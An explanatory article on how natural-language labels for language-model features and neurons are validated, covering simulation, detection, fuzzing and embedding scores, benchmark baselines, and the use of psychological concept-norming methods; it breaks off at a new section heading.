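# How to validate natural-language labels assigned to model features

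## What a label on a model feature claims

Language models compute with long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. They often record the answer as a label, a short phrase in ordinary language, such as "dates" or "plural nouns", that describes one quantity inside the model. A large model can yield millions of these quantities, so another language model usually writes the labels. Validating a label means finding out whether it correctly describes its quantity.

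In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) list features that they extracted from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Feature 1424 is labeled "date expressions". GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that assessed the features, gave a narrower explanation, that the feature marks the day of the month inside a date, as in "January 1" or "February 28", with no exceptions. But in the last of the three sample texts, which contains the date "1 January 2007", the marked word is the month, "January". Perhaps the feature really marks the second part of a date, which is the day in American order and the month in British order, but three examples are too few to settle this.

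### Neurons, features and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers for every token. A neuron is one of these numbers. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines it more exactly as one intermediate dimension of a layer's feed-forward network, the part that works on each token separately. The neuron's value on a token is its activation, and the neuron fires when that value is above zero.

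Neurons would be the obvious thing to label, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on unrelated kinds of input. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their remedy was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal state as a sum of a few features out of many thousands:

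x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here x is the list of numbers the model holds for a token, b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern across those numbers, and f₁(x) is the activation of feature 1, which is never negative. Training pushes the sum towards x and most activations to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on each token.

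This training does not involve meanings. It produces each feature as a pattern and an activation, and somebody has to name it. Neurons also have to be named, and the word "feature" covers them too.

### Where labels come from

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most later work follows. A researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records the feature's activation on every token, and keeps the texts where the activation is highest. A second language model, the explainer, receives these texts with the activations and writes a short description of what the feature fires on. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 as the explainer to label the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model.

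The explainer therefore receives examples only from the top of the feature's range and has to guess the rest. Shi and colleagues kept a text only if the activation exceeded 15, and kept at most two texts for each distinct token. The "1 January 2007" example, at 15.03, barely exceeded that threshold. GPT-4o had no chance to describe what feature 1424 does at an activation of 5, and it received no texts chosen because the feature stayed at zero.

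Explainers can also misdescribe the examples they are given. For feature 19 in the same list, "enumeration or distribution", GPT-4o's explanation cites the words "each", "neither", "all" and "both". Shi and colleagues print three texts under it, but none of these words is marked in them, and all three texts are about moving on to the next thing.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), treats a label as a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour. It rates the evidence for a label as weak if it consists only of selected activating examples. The evidence is moderate if the label also predicts activation on unseen texts, both those that activate the feature and those that don't, and stronger if the label also remains accurate on difficult counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

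### Four claims in one word

Even a label as short as "dates" can imply at least four claims about a feature's behaviour, and evidence for one may not support the others.

On the plainest reading, the label "dates" means that the feature fires on dates and on nothing else. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) make this precise by requiring that, for every text in a test set, the activation is above zero if and only if the label covers the text. Someone must still decide what the label covers. Huang and colleagues point out that "between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include the end years. It is also arguable whether "dates" covers "Tuesday", "1945" or "Christmas".

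**Strength.** A reader may instead take the label to describe what activates the feature most strongly. Templeton and colleagues found a feature whose strongest activations were essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and monuments. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" describes that feature's strongest activations but not its full range. A date feature could likewise fire strongly on full dates and faintly on prices and version numbers. A label can also correctly describe when a feature fires but mislead readers about how strongly. For example, a feature might fire on all dates and only on dates, but most strongly on a bare "31" and least on "4 July 1776", which would reverse the order expected by a reader who assumed the clearest dates ranked highest. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) isolates this case with 80 artificial features, each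 with two explanations that agree on which scenes make it fire but disagree on which scene makes it fire more.

How much the weak activations matter is debatable. Templeton and colleagues are fairly unconcerned about them because the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. That is a reasonable position for someone who wants to know what the feature mostly does, but less so for someone who counts every activation above zero as a detection.

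Some labels describe a feature's effect on what the model writes next. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalyses 722 features labelled by human experts, and the labels include both "plural nouns" and "promotes plural verbs". If a feature fires on "the deadline is" and makes a date more likely to follow, the label "dates" describes its output but not its input. Another feature might fire on every date without the rest of the model using it. Huang and colleagues account for this possibility by distinguishing information that a model encodes from information that it uses. Telling these cases apart requires an intervention, which means changing the feature's value while the model runs. Templeton and colleagues first showed that a feature responded to errors in computer code, then ran separate experiments to see whether it also changed what the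 model wrote.

People who write that a model uses "the dates feature" assume that the label identifies a single feature. McCann's 722 features have only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features share a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone belongs to 101 of them. Singling out one feature in 722 takes about 9.5 bits of information, and the average label supplies 6.65, which leaves the equivalent of about seven equally likely candidates. These figures overstate the practical problem somewhat, because they pool two models and many layers, and a researcher normally knows which layer a feature is in. McCann also notes that much of the collection comes from one conceptual region. But labels repeat even within a single location, one of which has ten features labeled "she". McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat even more often, though he did not test that.

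A larger SAE can have several features that share a label, because one feature may split into many. Templeton and colleagues found that a single "San Francisco" feature in their smallest SAE became two features in the next size up and eleven in the largest. If a date feature split in the same way, one of the resulting features might fire on years and another on the dates in contracts, and an explainer could reasonably label both "dates". A label can also be unique but wrong, as it would be if the only feature in the model labeled "dates" fired only on day numbers.

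### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

For the firing claim, at least, the size of an error is easy to measure. Huang and colleagues use two standard quantities:

- Precision: of the inputs that the label covers, the share on which the feature fires.
- Recall: of the inputs on which the feature fires, the share that the label covers.

A label that is too broad has low precision, because it covers inputs that don't activate the feature. A label that is too narrow has low recall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. The label "pet" scores 1 on both measures. "Animal" also has a recall of 1, but its precision is 0.5 because three of the six animals don't activate the neuron. "Dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.67. Both measures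 are needed, because a label that is too broad or too narrow can still score 1 on one of them.

Precision and recall both depend on what counts as one input. Suppose "July 4, 1776" is three tokens, ignoring the comma, and feature 1424 fires only on the day. If each token is an input, the label "date expressions" covers three inputs and the feature fires on one, so precision is a third. If each text is an input, the same label may be perfect, because the feature fires somewhere in every passage with a full date. The label "day of the month" has higher precision on the tokens of that date, but on "1 January 2007" its precision and recall are both zero if the feature fires only on "January". The threshold for firing also matters, because the label "Golden Gate Bridge" has low recall if every activation above zero counts and high recall if only the strong ones do.

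Real labels often make errors of both precision and recall. Huang and colleagues examined a neuron labeled "days of the week". It fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but did not fire on "Thursday" in one about groceries, which lowers the label's precision. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, which lowers the label's recall.

Machine-written labels seem to be too broad more often than too narrow. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains how this happens. Suppose a feature fires on "Tom" only when it follows "Hello". If "Tom" appears only after "Hello" in the available texts, the explainer will probably leave out the condition, and the label will still get a perfect score when tested on the same kind of text. In the paper's tests where a regular expression (a formal text pattern) defined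 the correct answer, about half the descriptions were essentially perfect, and the other half tended, to varying degrees, towards high recall and low precision.

Sometimes a broad label misses the feature altogether. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, labels as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which turned out to concern the programming language Dart.

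Rewording a label will not always fix low precision, because the feature itself may be unreliable. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had language models write new texts that resembled a feature's activating examples, without using labels. Many features that looked interpretable often failed to activate on these texts, even though human raters confirmed the resemblance.

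Papers differ in which measure they call precision and which they call recall. Huang and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the feature. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, start from a concept and treat the neuron as a detector for it, which swaps the two terms. For them, low precision can mean that the neuron is more general than the concept. *A is for Absorption* (2024) follows the detector convention for features that respond to a word's first letter. So does *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), where a feature for words starting with S fires on seven out of ten such words and gets a recall of 70%. Huang and colleagues would call that a precision of 70%. Oikarinen and colleagues regard the choice as arbitrary but note that it has led to conflicting definitions in the literature. Templeton and colleagues use another pair of names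 for roughly the same two measures.

| Question | Label predicts feature (Huang and colleagues) | Feature detects concept (Gurnee and colleagues) | Templeton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the inputs the label covers, on what share does the feature fire? | Precision | Recall | Sensitivity |
| Of the inputs on which the feature fires, what share does the label cover? | Recall | Precision | Specificity |

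### What a wrong label costs

Bricken and colleagues list monitoring among the uses of a good set of features, which means watching a feature and acting when it fires. Suppose an auditor watches a feature labeled "deception". If the label is too broad, the feature fires on only some deceptive texts, so the auditor should take little reassurance when it doesn't fire. The auditor will spend time on alarms unrelated to deception if the label is too narrow. A label that is too broad is probably worse, since nothing draws attention to the error. A mistake about the effect claim is a different problem. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and power-seeking but warned against reading much into their existence, because a model can represent lies without telling any.

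In circuit analysis, where researchers trace how features act on one another to produce an answer, the label is often the finding. A diagram that shows "date expressions" feeding into a weekday calculation suggests that the model has detected a date. If the feature encodes the day number, it supplies one of the quantities in the sum, which is a different account of the computation. Shared labels make such diagrams more ambiguous. McCann recommends reading "the model uses a plural-nouns feature" as "the model uses one of the features with that label", since 101 features in his collection share it.

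The risk is most direct for engineers who want to edit a model. Huang and colleagues warn that changing a neuron won't change the model's behaviour if the neuron plays no part in producing the output, even if its label is right about when it fires.

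## Scoring a label by predicting activations from it

If a label is correct, a person or model that has read only the label should be able to predict where the feature will fire in a new text. Bills and colleagues turned this idea into a score in 2023. A language model, the judge, reads the label and predicts the feature's activation on every token of some test texts. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. They called the method simulation because the judge imitates the feature using its label. Most scores that researchers use today are versions of this test that need less compute.

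### How simulation scoring works

In the original work, GPT-4 wrote the labels and acted as the judge. The judge's prompt contains a few solved examples from other neurons, followed by the label and a text split into tokens, but no activations from the neuron under test. The judge predicts each token's activation as a whole number from 0 to 10 and is told that most activations will be 0.

Forcing the judge to commit to one number would hide its doubts. Bills and colleagues instead looked at the probability that the judge assigned to each possible number and took the average of the numbers, weighted by probability. Suppose the label is "dates" and the token is "March", which might be a month or a verb. The judge puts 45% on "8", 27% on "0" and 18% on "10", and the other 10% goes to tokens that are not numbers in the range. Leaving those out and rescaling the rest to add up to 100% gives 50%,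 30% and 20%, so the prediction (the expected value) is

0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 6

Querying the judge separately for each token is slow. In the faster version, the researcher writes "unknown" after every token, runs the whole text through the judge once, and reads off the probability the judge assigned to each number at the position of each "unknown".

The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the predictions s:

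r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

The sums run over the pooled tokens of all the test texts, and ā and s̄ are the averages of a and s. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. If the judge predicts the same value for every token, the denominator is zero, so the label has no score.

Suppose a feature fires only on the third token of a six-token text, with activations (0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0). The judge predicts (0, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0), which is right about the third token but a false alarm on the fifth. The actual and predicted activations average 1.67 and 3.33. The numerator of the correlation is 66.7 and the denominator is √(83.3 × 133.3) = 105.4, so the correlation is 0.63. A less confident prediction of 5 on the fifth token would have raised it to 0.88.

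Adding more tokens on which the judge correctly predicts zero raises the correlation only slightly. With 60 tokens and the same single hit and false alarm, the correlation is 0.70, and it never rises above 0.71. That limit is the square root of precision times recall, which here is √(0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.71. The same formula holds approximately whenever the feature fires rarely and both the predictions and the activations are either on or off. Correlation therefore penalizes labels that are too broad as well as those that are too narrow, as long as the test texts contain places where such labels lead to wrong predictions.

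The judge predicts activations on an arbitrary scale of 0 to 10, so a further step, calibration, converts the predictions into the neuron's units. If the neuron's activations are about half as large as the predictions, for example, a prediction of 6 becomes 3. The ordinary score doesn't need calibration, because it is a correlation and rescaling doesn't change a correlation. Calibration matters for measures that depend on the size of the errors, and for ablation scoring, in which researchers overwrite the neuron's activations with the predictions while the model runs and measure how much the output changes. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes ablation scoring as the gold standard of the original work. It took a lot of computation, and Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation after finding it a reasonable substitute.

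### Which texts to score on

For each neuron, Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and gave the explainer the 20 with the highest activations. They then needed other texts for the test. Random texts fairly represent the neuron's ordinary behaviour. However, because most neurons fire rarely, a small random sample may contain so little firing that the correlation depends on a handful of tokens.

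Their alternative, top-and-random scoring, mixes strongly activating texts with random ones, so the neuron always fires somewhere in the test. It also penalizes labels for polysemantic neurons less, since no short label may be right for such a neuron across all texts. Atkinson and Feucht present it as a way to test the method assuming that someone will eventually solve the problem of polysemantic neurons.

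Scores on the mixed texts were higher, but the difference is hard to interpret because the mixture is also an easier test. Oikarinen and colleagues find that correlation passes their two sanity checks for evaluation measures, while top-and-random sampling fails. Comparing two simulation scores requires knowing which kind of text each one used.

### The results for GPT-2 XL

More than 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, roughly one in 300, had a label that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of labels scored poorly. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores were lower in later layers and dropped sharply for larger models. Bills and colleagues judged most of the well-explained neurons not very interesting.

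A low score has several possible causes, so low scores alone don't show that most of the labels were wrong. The label may be bad, or the neuron may do something that no short phrase can describe. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) points out that scores of this type make it difficult to separate those two cases. The judge may also be poor at predicting activations even from a good label.

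The models of 2023 seem to have been part of the problem. Humans wrote better labels than GPT-4 and were also better judges than the models, although larger models did better at both jobs than smaller ones. Current models would probably do better still, so the figures for GPT-2 XL are likely out of date.

When the same model writes and reads the labels, a label could score well by containing hints that mean nothing to a human reader. To check for this, Bills and colleagues also asked people to compare labels, and people preferred the ones with higher scores.

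The team said a score of 0.8 means that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour on its top-activating texts. They warned that even the thousand high-scoring labels could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, and Huang and colleagues later audited the labels for this kind of failure.

Leo Gao, a member of the team, had noticed early on that the labels tended to be too broad. One remedy was to have GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples to a label, record the neuron's activations on them, and have GPT-4 rewrite the label based on the results. Revised labels scored higher, which suggests that explainers had lacked information that was easy to collect, since nobody had shown them texts chosen as possible counterexamples.

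The team also searched for weighted combinations of neurons that were easier to explain than single neurons, alternating between writing a label for a combination and adjusting the weights to raise its score. In layer 10, this brought the average score to 0.718 on top-and-random texts, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons. Some of the improvement must come from optimizing the score directly. Still, the result was consistent with the idea behind sparse autoencoders, which also replace neurons with combinations of them.

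### Replacing numbers with yes or no

Simulation was too expensive for the number of features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) soon produced. Neuronpedia's early scoring service ran GPT-4 on 20 texts of 64 tokens each, which cost about 30 cents per score. At that price, scoring one label per neuron would cost about $92,000 for GPT-2 XL, and scoring one per feature would cost around $10 million for an SAE with 34 million features.

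In July 2024 EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published a cheaper approach. The group estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) developed the approach into four scores based on when a feature fires and one based on its effect on the output.

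Paulo and colleagues simplify the task mainly by predicting only whether the feature fires, not how strongly. An SAE feature is at zero almost everywhere, so whether it fires gives most of the information about its activation. A label can then be used as a classifier that sorts texts into activating and non-activating ones. To score a label, they typically use 100 activating texts and 100 random texts on which the feature stays at zero. They take ten activating texts from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so weak activations count as much as strong ones.

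EleutherAI's second reason for the change was that simulation penalizes overly broad labels too little. As with the "Tom" label, a missing condition doesn't lower the score when nearly every test text meets it. A classifier is also tested on texts where the feature doesn't fire. But random texts rarely contain the relevant word at all, so in such cases the improvement is smaller than it seems.

### Detection and fuzzing

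In detection, the judge reads the label and five short texts in random order, and returns a 1 for each text it predicts will activate the feature and a 0 for the others. It doesn't have to identify the token responsible. The prompt includes solved examples, one of which uses a label about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The correct answers are 1 for a text about a tackle and a guard but 0 for one about a defensive end. This example is slightly confusing because it is hard to see how the label covers the first text and not the second.

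Fuzzing puts brackets around some of the tokens in each text, and the judge decides whether every bracketed token fits the label. The brackets surround the tokens on which the feature fires in texts that activate it, and randomly chosen tokens in the other texts.

In EleutherAI's first, more demanding version of fuzzing, the wrongly marked items were also texts that activate the feature, but with the brackets moved to tokens on which it doesn't fire. The judge therefore couldn't reject an item just because its subject didn't match the label. The judge, Llama 3 70B, failed badly at spotting these items, and EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, the fuzzing score on its site in 2026, instead puts random brackets in texts where the feature never fires. These items are probably easier to reject, because both the text and the marked words are usually unrelated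 to the label.

Both scores are usually reported as accuracy, and guessing scores 0.5 when the two kinds of text are equally common. Paulo and colleagues report median scores of about 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection on more than 500 features, mostly from an SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. A typical label is clearly informative, but predictions based on it are still wrong for about a quarter of the texts.

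Because the test covers the whole activation range, it can expose labels that describe only the strongest examples. An explainer given only the top examples for one feature labeled it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. An explainer given examples from the whole range added the words "buff" and "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The first label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and the second scored 0.95 and 0.93.

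But a wider range of examples doesn't always help. For another feature, the top examples led to a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. The wider sample led to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54 respectively. The weak activations seem to have obscured a pattern that was clear in the strong ones.

### Surprisal and embedding scores

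The other two scores do without a judge's verdict. Surprisal scoring relies on the fact that a language model assigns a probability to any text. If a label describes a text well, reading the label first should make the text less surprising to the model. Paulo and colleagues compute the benefit as

log p(text | label) − log p(text | "Various unrelated sentences")

where the second description is a fixed dummy. They then check whether the benefit is larger for activating texts than for the rest. The final score is the chance that a randomly chosen activating text shows a larger benefit than a randomly chosen non-activating one, so 0.5 again corresponds to guessing. Their scorer is the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, meaning the model before any training to follow instructions. It has to process each text twice, once with the label and once with the dummy.

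Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query. An embedding model with 400 million parameters represents the label and each test text as a list of numbers. The score measures how reliably the activating texts lie closer to the label than the non-activating texts do, using the same ranking calculation as surprisal scoring. A model with 7 billion parameters did not produce significantly better scores.

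### Costs and agreement

The table gives Paulo and colleagues' estimates for 100 test texts per feature. The prices assume Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, except for embedding. The agreement figures are rank correlations, which measure how similarly two scores rank the same labels. The correlations with simulation scores come from 800 labels, and those with human ratings come from 81.

| Score | What the judge or model produces | Cost per 100,000 features | Agreement with simulation | Agreement with human ratings |
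|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | An activation for every token | $3,600 in one pass, $18,700 token by token | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Yes or no to the marked tokens in each text | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Yes or no to each text | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | The similarity of each text to the label | About $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | The probability of each text, with and without the label | Not listed | 0.15 | 0.34 |

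The cheaper, one-pass version of simulation is often unavailable because it requires the judge's probabilities at positions inside the prompt, and Paulo and colleagues note that the companies behind the leading closed models don't provide them. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, token-by-token simulation would have cost about $219,000 per 100,000 features, compared with $5,500 for detection.

Fuzzing agrees best with simulation because both depend on picking the right tokens. Detection, surprisal and embedding depend mainly on picking the right texts, so their weaker agreement with simulation is not necessarily a fault. Mistakes by the simulation judge may also explain part of the disagreement. When Paulo and colleagues replaced the Llama judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a smaller set of 100 features, simulation's agreement with all four other scores rose slightly.

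Individual disagreements between scores are often easier to learn from than the averages. One label, about URLs that contain query parameters, scores 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing judge only has to notice whether the brackets surround part of a link, while the simulation judge has to predict which parts of the link the feature fires on, which the label doesn't specify. The label can be trusted to show that the feature responds to links, but it is nearly useless for predicting activations on individual tokens.

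A feature for verbs that link a subject to further information scores 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The judge recognizes "is" as a linking verb when it has brackets around it. But linking verbs are common in ordinary English, and the label is too vague about context to separate the texts in which the feature fires from those in which it doesn't.

Embedding scores can be too high or too low. A feature whose label mentions words for direction and movement scores 0.74 on embedding but 0.04 on simulation. Most of its activating texts involve motion, so they resemble the label, but in one text the simulation judge picked "waited" and missed "to close down", where the feature fired. Another feature fires on "plus" used as a conjunction. Its label scores 0.73 on simulation, because the judge finds the right word, but 0.43 on embedding, because texts containing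 "plus" can be about anything.

Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score where possible, with fuzzing to check the tokens and detection to check the texts. They see embedding as a quick way to find labels that need more work. Their advice seems right, although none of the four scores can measure precision well if the non-activating texts are all random.

### The scores in use in 2026

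Neuronpedia uses both generations of methods. Many of its labels come from Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, an adaptation of the 2023 explainer to newer models. Its fuzzing score, *eleuther_fuzz*, follows Paulo and colleagues and uses 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 non-activating ones. Neuronpedia reports balanced accuracy:

score = (share of activating texts judged correctly + share of non-activating texts judged correctly) / 2

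A judge that gives the same answer to everything gets 0.5, however many texts of each kind there are.

Many labels on Neuronpedia have no score. For feature 0 in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, the site lists one label by GPT-4 Turbo, about personal names or locations, and another by GPT-5, about a specific NBA player and sequences of repeated numerals. They can hardly both be right. Each is marked "No Scores", so a visitor has only the examples to help choose between them.

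*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, uses a form of detection with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the procedure in detail. The explainer writes a label from 15 passages of 21 tokens each, in which brackets mark every token whose activation exceeds 1% of the maximum. The judge then receives the label and 14 new passages without brackets, and lists the ones where it predicts the feature will fire. The score is the share of the 14 passages that the judge classifies correctly.

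Ten of those 14 passages are random, two contain the feature's highest activations, and two come from a draw that favours strong activations. Since a typical feature almost never fires in a random passage, a judge that lists nothing will usually be right about ten of the 14 and score 0.71. The same answers would score 0.5 on Neuronpedia's formula. A SAEBench score of 0.75 is therefore barely better than having no label, while a fuzzing score of 0.75 on Neuronpedia is respectable. The high baseline also leaves little room between the scores of good and bad labels. This may contribute to a weakness that Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge: automated interpretability scores in general often fail to distinguish between SAE designs.

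Researchers still use correlation scoring for neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system that uses several language-model agents to label polysemantic neurons, uses activation correlation to measure its improvement over single-pass explainers.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scores labels by their agreement with existing ones instead of by predicting activations. They train a language model to write a label directly from the pattern that a feature adds to the model's internal state, without seeing any texts. A label succeeds if a judge finds that it agrees with the one on Neuronpedia. Because Neuronpedia's labels vary substantially in reliability, Meng and colleagues first use a language model to discard the weaker ones. On 1,000 features that passed the stricter version of this filter, their best model's labels agreed with the reference labels 56.1% of the time. They acknowledge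 that agreement doesn't prove a label correct, because the reference labels are themselves guesses from activating examples. If a reference label is too broad, a new label with the same fault counts as a success.

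## Listing what a label covers, with methods from concept norming

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all let the judge decide what a label covers. If the judge takes "dates" to include "Tuesday" and the feature stays at zero there, the score drops, but nobody can tell whether the label was wrong or the judge read it too broadly. Deciding what the label covers before looking at any activations removes that doubt. Psychologists have done this for ordinary words since the 1950s by asking many people the same question and counting the answers. They call the resulting data "norms".

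### Naming the members of a category

The simplest task is category production. Participants read a category name, such as "fruit", and name as many members as they can, usually within 30 or 60 seconds. For each answer, the researchers record the production frequency, which is the number of participants who gave it. Battig and Montague published the best-known norms of this kind in 1969, with 442 American students and 56 categories. Van Overschelde and colleagues repeated and extended the study in 2004 with more than 600 participants per category, and dropped every answer that fewer than 5% of participants gave.

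The 5% cut-off is still in use, and it removes most answers. In *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing*, Zheng, Brady and colleagues (2026) gave 1,011 Australian adults 60 seconds to list members of each of ten categories. They collected 376 different answers for "furniture", and only 32 passed the cut-off. Some of the other 344 are surely furniture. Production frequency measures how readily an item comes to mind, so a low count is weak evidence that the item falls outside the category.

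The answers also depend on where and when the participants live. The four dances named most often in 1969 were the waltz, frug, twist and foxtrot, and in 2004 they were ballet, tango, salsa and hip hop. Zheng and colleagues found that the blue tit, the second most common answer for "bird" in recent British norms, did not appear on the Australian list. The two countries' lists of precious stones were very similar. For a label such as "dates", American participants would mostly write the month first and British participants the day first. A researcher who asked only Americans could easily miss "1 January 2007", the example that cast doubt on the label of feature 1424.

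The British norms, collected in 2017 and 2018, include a measure of how much participants' lists differ from one another:

openness = 1 − (average number of members each participant names / number of different members named by at least two participants)

"Month" scores 0.02, because nearly everyone names all twelve. "Emotion" scores 0.74 and "tree" 0.78, because each participant names a different handful.

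### Listing properties, then checking them

To build property norms, researchers give people a single concept and have them list what is true of it. Antal and de Almeida (2026) review the English-language sets in *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects*. McRae and colleagues published one of the most widely used sets in 2005. About 725 participants filled in booklets of 20 to 24 nouns, with ten blank lines for each noun. Thirty people worked on each of the 541 nouns, and the norms include the properties that at least five of them listed.

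*The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013) covers 638 concepts and also used 30 people per concept. The 123 participants worked online and gave at least five properties for each concept. The researchers lowered the cut-off for including a property to two people so that others could choose their own cut-off.

The first automatic count for "turtle" shows how much the cut-off matters. The most common property was a shell, which 23 people listed. Four people listed a tail and four listed flippers, so a cut-off of five would delete both. Two people wrote "shy", which a cut-off of two keeps. Only one person wrote that turtles are cold-blooded, so both cut-offs remove this true property.

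More participants would help with rare answers. Antal and de Almeida consider 30 participants per concept too few, and collected responses from 100 people for each of 260 drawings. But a larger sample may not recover features that people leave out because they seem too obvious to mention. In one set of norms, nobody listed "has lungs" for any living thing.

The usual remedy is verification, in which people judge whether a concept has a given property instead of listing properties themselves. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, give the example of long necks. Most people list a long neck as a property of giraffes and swans but of few other things. When asked directly, though, most agree that a duck, a beer bottle and a cello have one too.

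Verification takes a lot of work because every concept has to be checked against every property. With 786 concepts and about 8,200 properties, there are more than 6.4 million pairs, so Suresh and colleagues had people judge only a random sample. The 556 participants judged 10,545 pairs, and each pair received at least five judgments.

| Task | Source | Participants | What the researchers count | Cut-off |
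|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name members of a category | Van Overschelde and colleagues | More than 600 per category | People who name the item | 5% |
| Name members of a category | Zheng and colleagues | 1,011 | People who name the item | 5% |
| List properties of a concept | McRae and colleagues | About 725, with 30 per concept | People who list the property | 5 of 30 |
| List properties of a concept | Devereux and colleagues | 123, with 30 per concept | People who list the property | 2 of 30 |
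| Accept or reject a property | Suresh and colleagues | 556, with at least 5 per pair | People who accept the pair | All judges agree |

### Norming a feature label

The same tasks work for a feature label, with some changes. For the label "verse numbers", the procedure could run as follows.

1. Thirty people who have not seen the feature, or any text that activates it, read the label and spend one minute listing things it covers. They might write "John 3:16", "Psalm 23:4" or "verse 12".
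2. Another thirty people list things that a reader could easily confuse with verse numbers, such as clock times, chapter numbers, page numbers and football scores.
3. The researcher merges duplicates, puts each item into a short sentence and marks the relevant words. The researcher also adds items that nobody listed, taken from ordinary text.
4. Ten new people read the label and each sentence, and accept or reject the marked words. They may skip sentences they don't understand.
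5. The researcher sorts the items into members, non-members and disputed items.

The groups should be separate because people will probably accept whatever they have just written. The added items in step 3 serve the same purpose as the questions about beer bottles and cellos. Few people asked to list dates would write "the Ides of March" or "2007-01-01", but most would probably accept them.

Step 2 has no direct counterpart in the norms, but property lists can help with it. If people were asked to list properties of verse numbers, they might write that they follow a colon, come after a chapter number and appear in the Bible. Some near-misses have one of these properties, such as clock times, which also contain a colon, and chapter numbers, which also appear in the Bible. If the feature fires on a near-miss, the shared property suggests what the feature is responding to.

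Each item needs a sentence around it because "March" is a month in one text and a verb in another. Suresh and colleagues told their participants to accept properties that are only sometimes true, such as "brown" for a dog. That rule is reasonable for kinds of things, but a feature has a definite activation on each token, and the rule would count every "March" as a date. Marking the words that the label covers in each sentence also requires deciding whether it covers "16", "3:16" or the whole of "John 3:16", which matters when computing precision by token.

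Researchers can choose how many judges must agree. Suresh and colleagues built their reference set from pairs on which every judge agreed, with at least five judges per pair. Under that rule, with exactly five judges, an item that 90% of people would accept has a 59% chance of being classed as a member, and an item on which people are evenly divided has a 6% chance of being classed as either a member or a non-member. Requiring at least nine of ten judges to agree improves these chances to 74% and 2%.

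It is better to leave disputed items out of the main score and report how many there are, because settling them by majority vote would hide a fault in the label. Suppose six of ten judges accept "Qur'an 2:255" as a verse number. If the majority decides, a feature that stays at zero on that item would lower the label's precision, even though four of the judges never expected it to fire. There may be many disputed items, since participants in Suresh and colleagues' study disagreed about roughly 40% of the pairs. The remaining members and non-members can then serve as test inputs for the feature.

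### Faults that appear before any measurement

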